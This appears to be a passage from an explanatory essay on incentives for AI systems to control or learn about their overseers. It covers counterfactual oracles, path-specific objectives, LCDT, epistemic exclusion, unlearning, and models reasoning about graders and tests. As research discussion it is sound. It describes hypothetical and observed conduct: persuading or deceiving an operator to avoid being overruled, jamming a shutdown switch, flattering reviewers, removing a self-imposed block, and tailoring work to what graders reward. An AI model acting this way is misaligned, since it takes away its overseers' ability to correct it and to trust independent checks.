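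The test for a response incentive gives the same answer. An order based only on the direction of the smoke would fail it, because the program could learn nothing about growth from the order. If the operator enforced her orders by cutting the power, an order would pass, because the program could learn from it that the power might be cut that night. The program would then have a reason to obey, but if it could send messages, it might also have a reason to talk her out of enforcing the order. *The Veto Variable* says that, in general, an agent treats an override as a mere setback when it regards its goal as settled and the human's intervention has no corrective value for that goal.

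Carey's thesis proves that an AI system will not harm its overseer in a class of shutdown problems if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. But a program with a local goal, such as caring for plants, has a reason to obey only when obeying helps the plants. This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on obedience.

Even that reason can disappear as the program learns. Under Garber and colleagues' rule, a program whose sensors showed it everything the operator could tell about the plants would never need to wait for her judgement. She might know far more than it did about the school, the neighbours and the law, but none of that would affect its score. The program has to learn about only one greenhouse, so it could stop needing its operator much sooner than an agent that tries to serve human preferences in general, which has an enormous amount to learn.

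## Can the reasons to control be removed while the reasons to know remain?

The greenhouse program may not defer to an operator whose reasons have nothing to do with plants. Designers can instead let the program learn anything about her but make sure it gains nothing by changing what she does. An instrumental control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, while an incentive to know the variable requires only an open path, whichever way its arrows point. Cutting the directed path on either side of the variable removes the incentive to control it and can leave the incentive to know it intact.

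In the earlier example with a 0.3 chance of a planned power cut, removing the program's reason to control the operator makes its reason to know her plan five times as strong. The designers could disconnect the program's message line or score the program on the growth it would have achieved if its messages had no effect. Either way, it gains nothing by persuading her, and knowing her plan is worth 1.5 to it. That knowledge was worth only 0.3 when messages counted and worked half the time, because persuasion served part of the same purpose.

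### Answers that nobody reads

A question-answering system can have a reason to control the world even if it has the seemingly harmless goal of only giving answers that turn out to be right. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that the system's answers can change the events they predict. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and bring the bankruptcy about. Because people read the answer, the diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world. This completes the path answer → world state → reward, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on the world.

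Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the system's answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits to see what happens and rewards the system for its accuracy. If there is no erasure, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. The reward is

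$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ is the answer and $S$ is a scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$. The best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the system, that it knows some answer that would trick people into releasing it. Even then it has no reason to give that answer, because whenever people can read it the reward is already fixed at zero.

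Everitt and colleagues describe the design as removing a different arrow in each case. When people read the answer, nothing affects the reward, and when the system can earn a reward, its answer doesn't affect the world. The system still has an information incentive because it gains from any evidence about $F$. For example, if it were asked whether the greenhouse operator will cut the power tonight, it would benefit from seeing her calendar.

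The guarantee holds only if the automatic process cannot be manipulated and can find out the right answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to test the treatment even when the system's answer is hidden. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second system the same question. The first system might predict that they will, and its answer would then take account of how people react to the second system's answer.

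The design also wastes answers. If erasures hide one answer in a hundred, the system learns only from that one, which may be an urgent warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so real answers need not be hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the idea with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the second affects the reward.

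Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a system that may choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. Its answers can still affect the world, and it may still gain from changing the world, but it has few ways to do so. It therefore suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, and it works badly when naming an unlikely outcome can make that outcome likely. Combining systems is also risky. If only answers of up to 5 bits are certainly safe, two systems that each supply half of a 10-bit answer could together produce a dangerous one.

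### Predictions that make themselves true

To show how published and hidden predictions differ, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed amount unless the network's prediction was published, in which case it earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

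Suppose the network had learned from the published outcomes instead. After seeing a profit of 7.8, it would predict 7.8, and the company would earn 8.88. Predicting 8.88 would then raise the profit to about 9.53, and both numbers would keep rising towards 10.5, where the prediction is right. Each round of training would only correct the last round's error, without any plan to raise profits.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop. It calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the predictions don't change the data too strongly. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the data its own use produces. A system trained to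 find that optimum would have a reason to make the world easier to predict, while one that only keeps retraining would not, though it can still change the world a good deal, as the example of the companies shows.

A counterfactual oracle avoids the loop for each answer, because it learns only from answers that nobody read. But earlier answers that people did read still affect what it has to predict. If last month's published forecasts made a company richer, the oracle has to predict that richer company's profits in this month's hidden forecast.

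### Ignoring one kind of influence

Many systems are useless unless people see their output. A recommender system has to show its users something, and what it shows may change their opinions. It can get more clicks by learning what users like, as its designers intend, but also by making users' tastes more predictable, which the designers don't want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such tastes *delicate*, because it is hard to specify what they should be and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

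Their method compares each action $a$ with a default action $\bar{a}$, such as a random recommendation. It scores the action by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar{a}},\,a}$$

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action $a$ and then followed policy $\pi$, while the delicate variables $Z$ developed as they would under the default. The calculation cuts every arrow into the delicate variables from the agent's present and later actions, and from the parts of the world those actions can change. In reality the arrows remain, so the agent can still affect users' tastes, but doing so doesn't improve its score.

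In a toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores that plan as if the person stayed put, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. The agent responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them. For the same reason, its score doesn't reward pulling the person out of the river.

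Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users, in a setting taken from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The setting has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and those who get good recommendations come back more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to try to influence their loyalty. They tried three baselines: interests that never change, interests that change by a simple rule, and interests as they would develop under random recommendations.

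All three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before. Information about users' current interests could still help the system, because those interests determined what users clicked.

None of the baselines stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, and an accurate system caused more than they did because it repeatedly showed each user the same topics. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning unlikely to be harmed as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

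Calculating the score is also difficult. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine the effect that the method needs from experiments alone, so they have to compute it in a simulator or make further assumptions.

### Variables missing from the diagram

A path-specific objective protects only the variables its designers thought to list. Suppose the greenhouse designers list the power supply as delicate but forget that the operator sometimes opens the vents at midnight. The program then gains nothing from messages about the power, but it still gains from persuading her to keep the vents shut. It also gains from a false alarm that reveals her plans, unless the designers list her reaction to the alarm too. Disconnecting the message line has the same weakness, because if she can see the greenhouse lamps from her kitchen, the program can still signal to her by making them flicker.

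Even a diagram with the right variables may not be enough. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman criticise an earlier version of the method, which Carey and colleagues proposed in 2020. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A plain sword and a flashy, expensive one work equally well, but a player who loses to an opponent with the flashy sword comes to overrate it and buys it. If the game scores its choices as if the player's opinion hadn't changed, it predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent she faces, so it gains nothing by matching her with one who has the flashy sword.

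If an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword, losing to a mace makes the player overrate maces but also teaches her how to use one. The two changes always happen together, so the data can't show which of them makes her buy the mace. If the system attributes the purchase to her opinion, it will stop using the trick, as intended. But if it attributes the purchase to her new skill, it will predict that she would buy the mace even with her original opinion, and it will keep manipulating her.

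A reader replied to Armstrong and Gorman with a case where the method works. A site suggests posts one at a time, and a visitor leaves at the first one she doesn't click. She clicks on a post about cats half the time. She clicks on a first post about pandas 40 per cent of the time, but once she has read it, she clicks on every later panda post. With five suggestions, posts about pandas average 2 clicks and posts about cats about 0.97. If the site scores posts about pandas as if the first one hadn't changed her interests, their average falls to 0.66, so the site shows cats. The reader added that if every available post changes people's opinions, the site will change opinions whatever method it uses.

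Carey and colleagues agreed that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive on that variable, and they changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear. Armstrong and Gorman thought the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to act just as if it were manipulating people on purpose. The graphical result is correct for a system with the right causal model, but in the mace example the system could not learn which model is right from any amount of ordinary data.

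Armstrong and Gorman suggest basing the calculation on a random event in the future instead. Nothing the agent does now can reveal or affect such an event, so the confusion can't arise. The erasures of a counterfactual oracle are events of this kind, so that design is better founded than one that has to imagine an unchanged opinion.

### Treating other agents as beyond influence

Designers could also change how the agent reasons about its choices. The forum essay *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* starts from causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. Before an agent using LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) makes a choice, it cuts the last arrow on every path in its causal diagram that leads from that choice to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then chooses as if nothing it did could change those decisions.

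The cuts apply only while the agent is choosing. Between choices it can keep an accurate model of the world, including how people react to what it does. A greenhouse program using LCDT could still predict a power cut from the operator's calendar and heat early, but it would see no point in persuading her. It also wouldn't send a false alarm to learn her plans, since it would assume the alarm couldn't affect whether she came. It would lose its reason to upgrade the weather station at noon, because the upgrade helps only by changing the program's own decision at dusk. LCDT therefore removes many of the reasons to act on the outside world for information, as well as reasons to control people.

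This makes the agent much less useful. It sees no benefit in asking somebody to open a door, and if a person supplies its reward, it is indifferent between all its actions. The essay accepts this and proposes using such agents mainly to simulate other systems, such as a person who can consult simulated copies of herself.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's model labeling every agent as an agent. If the model represents the operator as a collection of nerve cells, none of them labeled as an agent, the program has no arrow to cut and may deceive her as before.

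Some objections in the essay's comments apply even with perfect labels. One commenter imagined two buttons. An LCDT agent assumes it can't change which one you press, but if it can predict your choice, it can swap the wires so that the button you press does what the agent wants. The greenhouse program could jam the power switch on nights when it expected the operator to use it. She would still make the same decision, but it would no longer affect the supply. The commenter allowed that the agent would have no reason to hide this, so overseers could often notice it in training. But correcting the tricks they noticed, the commenter argued, would leave the ones they didn't. One author replied that what to do after catching bad behaviour in training is a more general problem, which LCDT isn't meant to solve.

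An LCDT agent also has to assume that if it burned somebody's kite, the owner would be just as likely to go on flying it. A defender of LCDT accepted this, because an agent that only simulates others can do its job with such beliefs. But an agent that acts in the world might do a great deal of damage with them. It might even delete itself to free up disk space, since it would expect its future self to act as before.

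### A room that opens too late

Cohen and colleagues make a similar cut in the physical world, not just in a calculation. In their sealed room, the episode ends when the operator leaves, so the agent's actions cannot affect its reward through the outside world.

The agent still has reasons to know about the outside world. If the operator supplies data about cancer, for example, the agent can gain from an accurate model of how tumours respond to treatment. Its design also limits how it satisfies its curiosity, because the more it expects to learn in an episode, the more likely a human mentor is to take over and choose all the actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the mentor taking over falls to zero over time, while the agent comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would.

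These results assume that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers from the start. To guarantee that, the agent would have to simulate an enormous range of possible worlds, so nobody could run it as it stands.

The walls don't protect the operator, who reads the agent's text and types in its reward. The agent's actions can still affect its reward through her judgement. If the agent found that flattery earned more reward than good work, it would have a reason to flatter her.

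### Influence that training rewards anyway

All these guarantees concern the objective designers write down. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues showed that a training method can reward influence even when the objective does not include it. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would actually learn to act on it. Designers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden.

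In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent trained to value only the current round should never cooperate, and under an ordinary learning algorithm it almost never did.

Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that cooperated earned more in later rounds, so more of them survived, although none was trained to value later rounds. Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so in its experience cooperation often coincided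 with the high reward produced by earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues then tried the recommender simulation. Population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The effect appeared only in systems more than 60 per cent accurate. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people's interests, so the result is evidence that the training method made the change larger, not that real users behave this way.

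As a remedy, they moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed in a copy its own actions had affected. This worked well in the simple tests but not for the recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, the swapping at first slowed learning, which also slowed the drift, but later it improved accuracy and led to more drift. Their own method did better because it changed the part of the training that had rewarded the drift, which was the score that decided which learners survived.

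Everitt and colleagues later described a related problem in a common design where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor seeks only a good score, and no directed path runs from its action through the state of the world to that score, so by the single-agent test it has no instrumental control incentive on the world. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world.

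These experiments used tiny networks and invented users, but the same thing could happen to the greenhouse program. Suppose a company runs a hundred greenhouses, scores each program on one night at a time, and every month copies the programs with the best results. A program whose messages happened to make its operator reluctant to cut the power would do well on later nights. The company would copy it, even though no night's score counted the program's effect on later nights.

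### Prediction without goals

The designs above start with a reward-seeking system and remove some of its reasons to influence the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a system with no goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty. Such a system could know a great deal about its overseers, but it would have no utility that depended on their actions. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

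One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability was too high. A guardrail that understood the radio link in the earlier example could have stopped the greenhouse program from taking it over and silencing the flood alarm. Extensive knowledge of the outside world would make the program safer here, because the system with that knowledge would gain nothing from the plants' growth.

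The safety of this design depends on how developers train and select it. A predictor without goals can still make its own predictions come true, as in the loop of published profits. If developers test several versions and keep the one whose published forecasts come true most often, they may favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Scoring only predictions that nobody has read, as with a counterfactual oracle, would reduce this risk but leave less data to learn from.

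Users can also supply the missing goal. A user could ask the predictor which heater setting and which message to the operator would probably produce the most growth, carry out the answer automatically, and ask again an hour later. The predictor and the loop around it would then form an agent with a local goal, and that agent could use all the predictor's knowledge of the operator. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail could check this agent's actions, but only if whoever built the loop chose to use it.

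A predictor that learns only from existing records may also learn more slowly than one that can run experiments. If developers let it choose its own experiments and reward it for what it learns, they give it back a reason to act on the world.

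## Can an agent be built that does not want to know?

The designs in the last section let the greenhouse program learn about its operator and are meant to make that knowledge harmless. A more drastic design would keep it from learning about her at all. The program's own goal would give it no reason to avoid learning about her, because free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it well.

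The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved it in a note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which was unpublished when he died and came out in 1990.

### Why free information never hurts

The blog essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the choice that Good considered. An agent can pick one of the acts $A_1, \dots, A_n$ now, or it can first learn the answer to some question and then pick one of the same acts. If the possible answers are $E_1, E_2$ and so on, then

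$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \mathrm{EU}(A_j \mid E_k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,\mathrm{EU}(A_j \mid E_k) \;=\; \max_j \mathrm{EU}(A_j)$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns the answer first and can choose a different act for each answer. The middle is its expected utility if it has to choose the same act for every answer, which is all it can do without learning. An agent that has learned the answer can still choose the act it would have chosen without it, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better if some possible answer would change its choice.

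Information therefore never has negative value, assuming it is free and getting it doesn't affect anything the success of the acts depends on. According to Wheeler, the traditional view is that any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* objects that the general claim is false, because it fails when the proof's assumptions do. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, also considers theories of rational choice other than the one Good used.

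### When an agent does better not to know

Information can hurt an agent if other people react to what it knows. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose two growers know that frost will hit one of their greenhouses tonight, but not which. If both dislike risk, they will agree to share the loss. But if, before they sign, a forecast tells them both which greenhouse will be hit, the grower whose greenhouse is safe will refuse. Before hearing the forecast, both would have preferred that nobody publish it.

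The greenhouse program could be in a similar position. In the earlier power-cut example, the operator cuts the power on 30 per cent of nights whether or not the program can see her plan, and it averages 9.1 if it can and 7.6 if it can't. But suppose she holds back only because unexpected cuts damage the plants. Once she knows that the program can see a cut coming and heat early, she cuts the power on 90 per cent of nights. The program's average is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, which is lower than the 7.6 it would get if it couldn't see her plan.

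The program is worse off here because she knows it can see her plan. If it could read the plan in secret, she would have no reason to cut the power more often. The program therefore has a reason to convince her that it can't see the plan, either by giving up its access or by hiding it.

An agent may also prefer ignorance if it expects to use information badly. Suppose the program's heating routine follows every forecast, however unreliable. In the frost example, always heating yields 8, but following a forecast that is right six times in ten yields only 7.88. The program would gain 0.12 if it could disconnect the forecast at noon. But it would gain at least as much by correcting the routine, and then it would have no reason to avoid forecasts.

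### A gap in the agent's model

If an agent has no reason to stay ignorant, its designers have to impose ignorance on it. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) described a hypothetical AI that doesn't model some particular part of reality, or models it only crudely. He wrote that nobody had investigated how to build one.

It is hard to build an agent that does not want to know about one particular thing, because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could be very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. Your shopping, your electricity use and the noises your neighbours hear all depend partly on what is in the basement. To predict them accurately, the AI would probably construct something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

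He gives a similar example from mathematics, an AI that must never know whether 333 is prime. Its designers would have to stop it from adding up the digits of 333, because the total is 9 and any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. They would also have to decide what it should do if somebody asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

The greenhouse program could get around an exclusion in the same way. Suppose its designers prevent it from representing the operator's plan but let it read her calendar. It can learn from records of past nights that the power fails after certain entries. It will then heat early whenever it sees one, just as it would if it understood that the entries were plans. To stop this, the designers would have to hide the calendar and every other clue to the power cuts.

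Yudkowsky concedes that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice. Most reasons for wanting an exclusion don't require the AI to know nothing about the excluded part while predicting everything else perfectly. In the greenhouse, the most dangerous thing the program could learn is how to change the operator's mind. It could treat her as a source of random power cuts and choose a sensible heater setting without knowing what persuades her. But if it can send her messages and see what happens to the power, it may learn which ones persuade her.

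### The behaviorist genie

*Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies epistemic exclusion to minds. A "genie" is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only with an approved class of simple models. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

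Such an AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well. It would be less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and less likely to create detailed simulations of people that might be able to suffer. But most of the other problems of controlling it would remain. The restriction would also rule out some obvious ways of teaching it what people want.

In one of the two kinds of design the article considers, the AI may modify itself but must recognise when a modelling problem is about to involve a mind and switch to an approved model. This requires a class of human models that is clearly safe and a reliable way to tell when the AI is trying to model a human, even indirectly through something that people affect. In the greenhouse, the AI would have to notice that predicting the power supply means predicting the operator.

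The other design is an AI that can't improve itself and uses only algorithms its developers understand. The developers would have to approve each new subject before the AI could model it, and they would never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. This would take a great deal of supervision. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling every second, which would give its supervisors 86,400 requests a day to check.

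Paul Christiano, in a comment on Arbital, thought the idea too unlikely to be worth pursuing until more urgent work was done. He doubted people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was more or less under control until it started thinking about people. If that happened, he thought, something was deeply wrong with the AI and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

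Christiano's second objection is strong when the AI is supposed to share its users' aims, since thinking about its users shouldn't turn it against them. The objection is weaker when the agent has a local goal. The greenhouse program works as designed when it talks its operator out of a power cut, and it would not do so if it didn't know that she could be persuaded.

### Would the agent remove the block?

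If the agent can change its own design, an exclusion also has to survive those changes. Yudkowsky calls an exclusion *reflectively stable* if the AI doesn't want to model the excluded part, and so wouldn't remove the exclusion. By Good's theorem, an agent that values only its task would want to remove the exclusion whenever the hidden facts could improve its decisions and removing it would hardly set back the task.

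Designers could try to make the agent value its ignorance. Suppose the greenhouse program loses 2 points whenever its memory contains the operator's plan. Knowing the plan earns it only 1.5 points, so the program would rather not know it and would have no reason to remove the penalty. But it would lose no points for an equally useful prediction of the power supply. The designers would have to define what counts as knowing the plan, which is the same difficulty as in the basement problem.

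The forum essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that even an AI with good intentions would remove such a block. The block in its example stops the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case they find a way to manipulate it. The AI reads a science fiction story about a mysterious hacker who may not be on Earth, then notices that it can't think clearly about distant superintelligences. The block looks like a precaution by the AI's creators, but a superintelligence that has already manipulated the AI might be posing as them and have installed the block itself. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block.

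The author admits that this is a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. The scenario requires an AI that can notice the block, rewrite itself and doubt who made it. A heating program with fixed code could do none of this. The author suggests making the AI resistant to manipulation instead, but has no idea how to do that.

### Withholding facts from language models

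Developers can avoid the need for a block by never giving an AI system the facts. A language model learns mainly from huge collections of text, which developers can filter before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and removed text that might help somebody develop biological weapons.

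The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did no worse at unrelated tasks. Teaching them that knowledge afterwards was also hard. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the facts, rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of further training on harmful text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, covering 300 million tokens (short pieces of text).

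However, filtered models could use the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in context, the text a model reads while it works. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore find the information and apply it. Filtering limits what a model remembers, but doesn't stop it from understanding facts it is shown. Similarly, a greenhouse program that had never come across a power cut in training could still read in the operator's calendar that one was due tonight.

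Developers can also try to make a trained model forget facts, which they call *unlearning*. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the facts are really gone. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the retraining. For facts the models had learned in their original training, this restored 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information was evidently still there.

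A model may also work out a missing fact from scattered hints. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues further trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various well-known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky feared about the basement. But the inference was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

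None of these three studies withheld facts about a model's overseers. Those facts would probably be harder to hide than facts about weapons, because nearly every job involves instructions and corrections from the people the model works for, while most jobs require no knowledge of dangerous biology.

### Keeping an AI ignorant of its judges

The best reason to want an AI to know little about people may be that their judgement is then a better test of its work. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* with the example of an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Its developers first try it on invented cities, and its designs look good. Whether they should trust it with the real city depends partly on whether the AI models human approval. If it does, its designs may look good because it knows what people like to see.

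Suppose half the possible designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, a design they approve has an 82 per cent chance of being good. If the AI knows their habits well enough to get 80 per cent of its bad designs approved, the chance falls to 53 per cent, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

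Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of *independent audits*. They compare it to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests instead of the subject, so a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student has learned.

Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. If developers reject designs that look bad and adjust the AI until its designs look good, they may select an AI that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, not every time the AI looks for a design.

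They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. An AI that understands people well is already close to one that manipulates them, so a small error could have worse results than in an AI that understands only trains. For example, a mistake that reversed an AI's goal would probably do less harm if the goal were solving puzzles than if it were satisfying human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to make an AI useful without human models, because people then have to specify what they want in detail and usually leave something out. Even an apparently neutral task, such as designing a transport system for human passengers, reveals something about the people who set it. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model people very well or not do it at all, and should decide early which to do. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world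 would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models have instead trained them on human text.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed the idea with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models also rules out a valuable kind of oversight. If people inspect how an AI thinks and correct it, the AI will probably learn about them to satisfy them. An AI that knew nothing about people would have to be trained without those corrections, and might learn to think in dangerous ways that nobody caught.

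Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks and both deserve some work. He added that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah thought success was much less likely with little human modelling, so he wanted a lot more work on oversight. But he agreed it was worth steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

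Their disagreement partly depends on how overseers use what they find. If the greenhouse operator corrects the program every morning, it learns what she notices and what she misses. If she inspects it without giving feedback, it learns nothing about her, but it also doesn't improve. She could keep one kind of inspection secret and never use the results for training. That would preserve an independent check on a program that learned from her other corrections, although the check would become less independent each time she used it to choose which version of the program to keep.

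### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

An AI might not need to be kept ignorant if its task gives it no use for dangerous knowledge. Drexler (2019) argues this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, using machine translation as an example. A system needs to know about history, sport, chemistry and what motivates people to translate text on any subject well, but it only turns one text into another. Knowing more about the world improves its translations without widening its task.

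Drexler had explored the opposite approach in an earlier report. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published both that report and his 2019 one, described it as a way to separate the capacity to learn from knowledge of particular subjects. Developers would limit what a problem-solving system could do by controlling what it could read and letting it keep only specialised knowledge. In the 2019 report, Drexler still considers this useful for some purposes but says that other tasks need broad knowledge. Even dividing knowledge between specialised parts of a system would probably not create firm boundaries. For example, a part that translated books on the history of chemistry would work better if it could draw on both history and chemistry.

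The translation example is convincing because of how developers score the system. A system scored against an existing translation can't improve its score by changing what readers do, but one scored on readers' ratings might gain by flattering them. The greenhouse program is in a worse position than either, because the operator can lower its score by cutting the power. Drexler makes a similar distinction when he warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that tried to maximise its profits without limits.

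For systems that give advice, Drexler proposes a score that doesn't depend on whether anyone follows it. Suppose the greenhouse program only recommends heater settings and the operator decides whether to use them. If it is scored on actual growth, it can raise its score by exaggerating the danger of frost whenever that makes her more likely to follow good advice. Scoring it instead on the growth that would result if she followed its advice removes the incentive to persuade her. Drexler warns, however, that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

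He leaves open how many other tasks are like translation. He has since written that language models make the picture less reassuring. They have learned to imitate many kinds of people, so they could readily act like the most dangerous kind of agent even when their task gives them no reason to.

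## What have experiments and incidents with current AI systems shown?

The greenhouse program has a local goal because the example gives it one. Developers can't give a language model a goal so directly. They train it on scores for bounded tasks, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a person liked an answer. The model might come to value the score, the task, or something else that accompanied both during training, or it might have no stable goal at all. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably determining what goals such systems have.

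Nobody has shown that current AI systems hold local goals, and experiments on them can't directly confirm or refute what the diagrams imply. But the experiments can show whether training on a narrow score produces behaviour that a local goal would reward. An agent with such a goal may benefit from working out how its scorer judges, using what it knows about people, or acting outside its task to learn more.

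### Does training on a score lead models to model the scorer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some say in that reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its rate had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run.

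The rise suggests that training can make models more alert to tests. But a model can notice that a situation looks artificial with no idea how it will be scored. Models might also have noticed this just as often at the start of training and only later begun to write it down.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human judges. These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that training on scores produced the ability, since models also read a great deal about tests in ordinary text.

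Reasoning about the *grader*, the person or program that awards the score, is closer to what the information test predicts. Developers now also report this in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic (for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) and OpenAI (for GPT-5.6) report that copies of these 2026 models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without being prompted to.

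All of this evidence except Needham's depends on what models write. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and the reasoning it writes often doesn't match what it then does. Researchers can avoid relying on what the model writes by using a *probe*, a small program that they train to read one fact from the model's internal activity.

Arghal and colleagues used probes on a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. The model's internal activity contained a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. After the model had reasoned about its next move, its internal activity carried less information about the map and more about the move. A model's internals can therefore contain information that somebody reading its answer would miss. But the experiment didn't test whether a model represents a grader's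 preferences, and finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Does the knowledge change how models behave?

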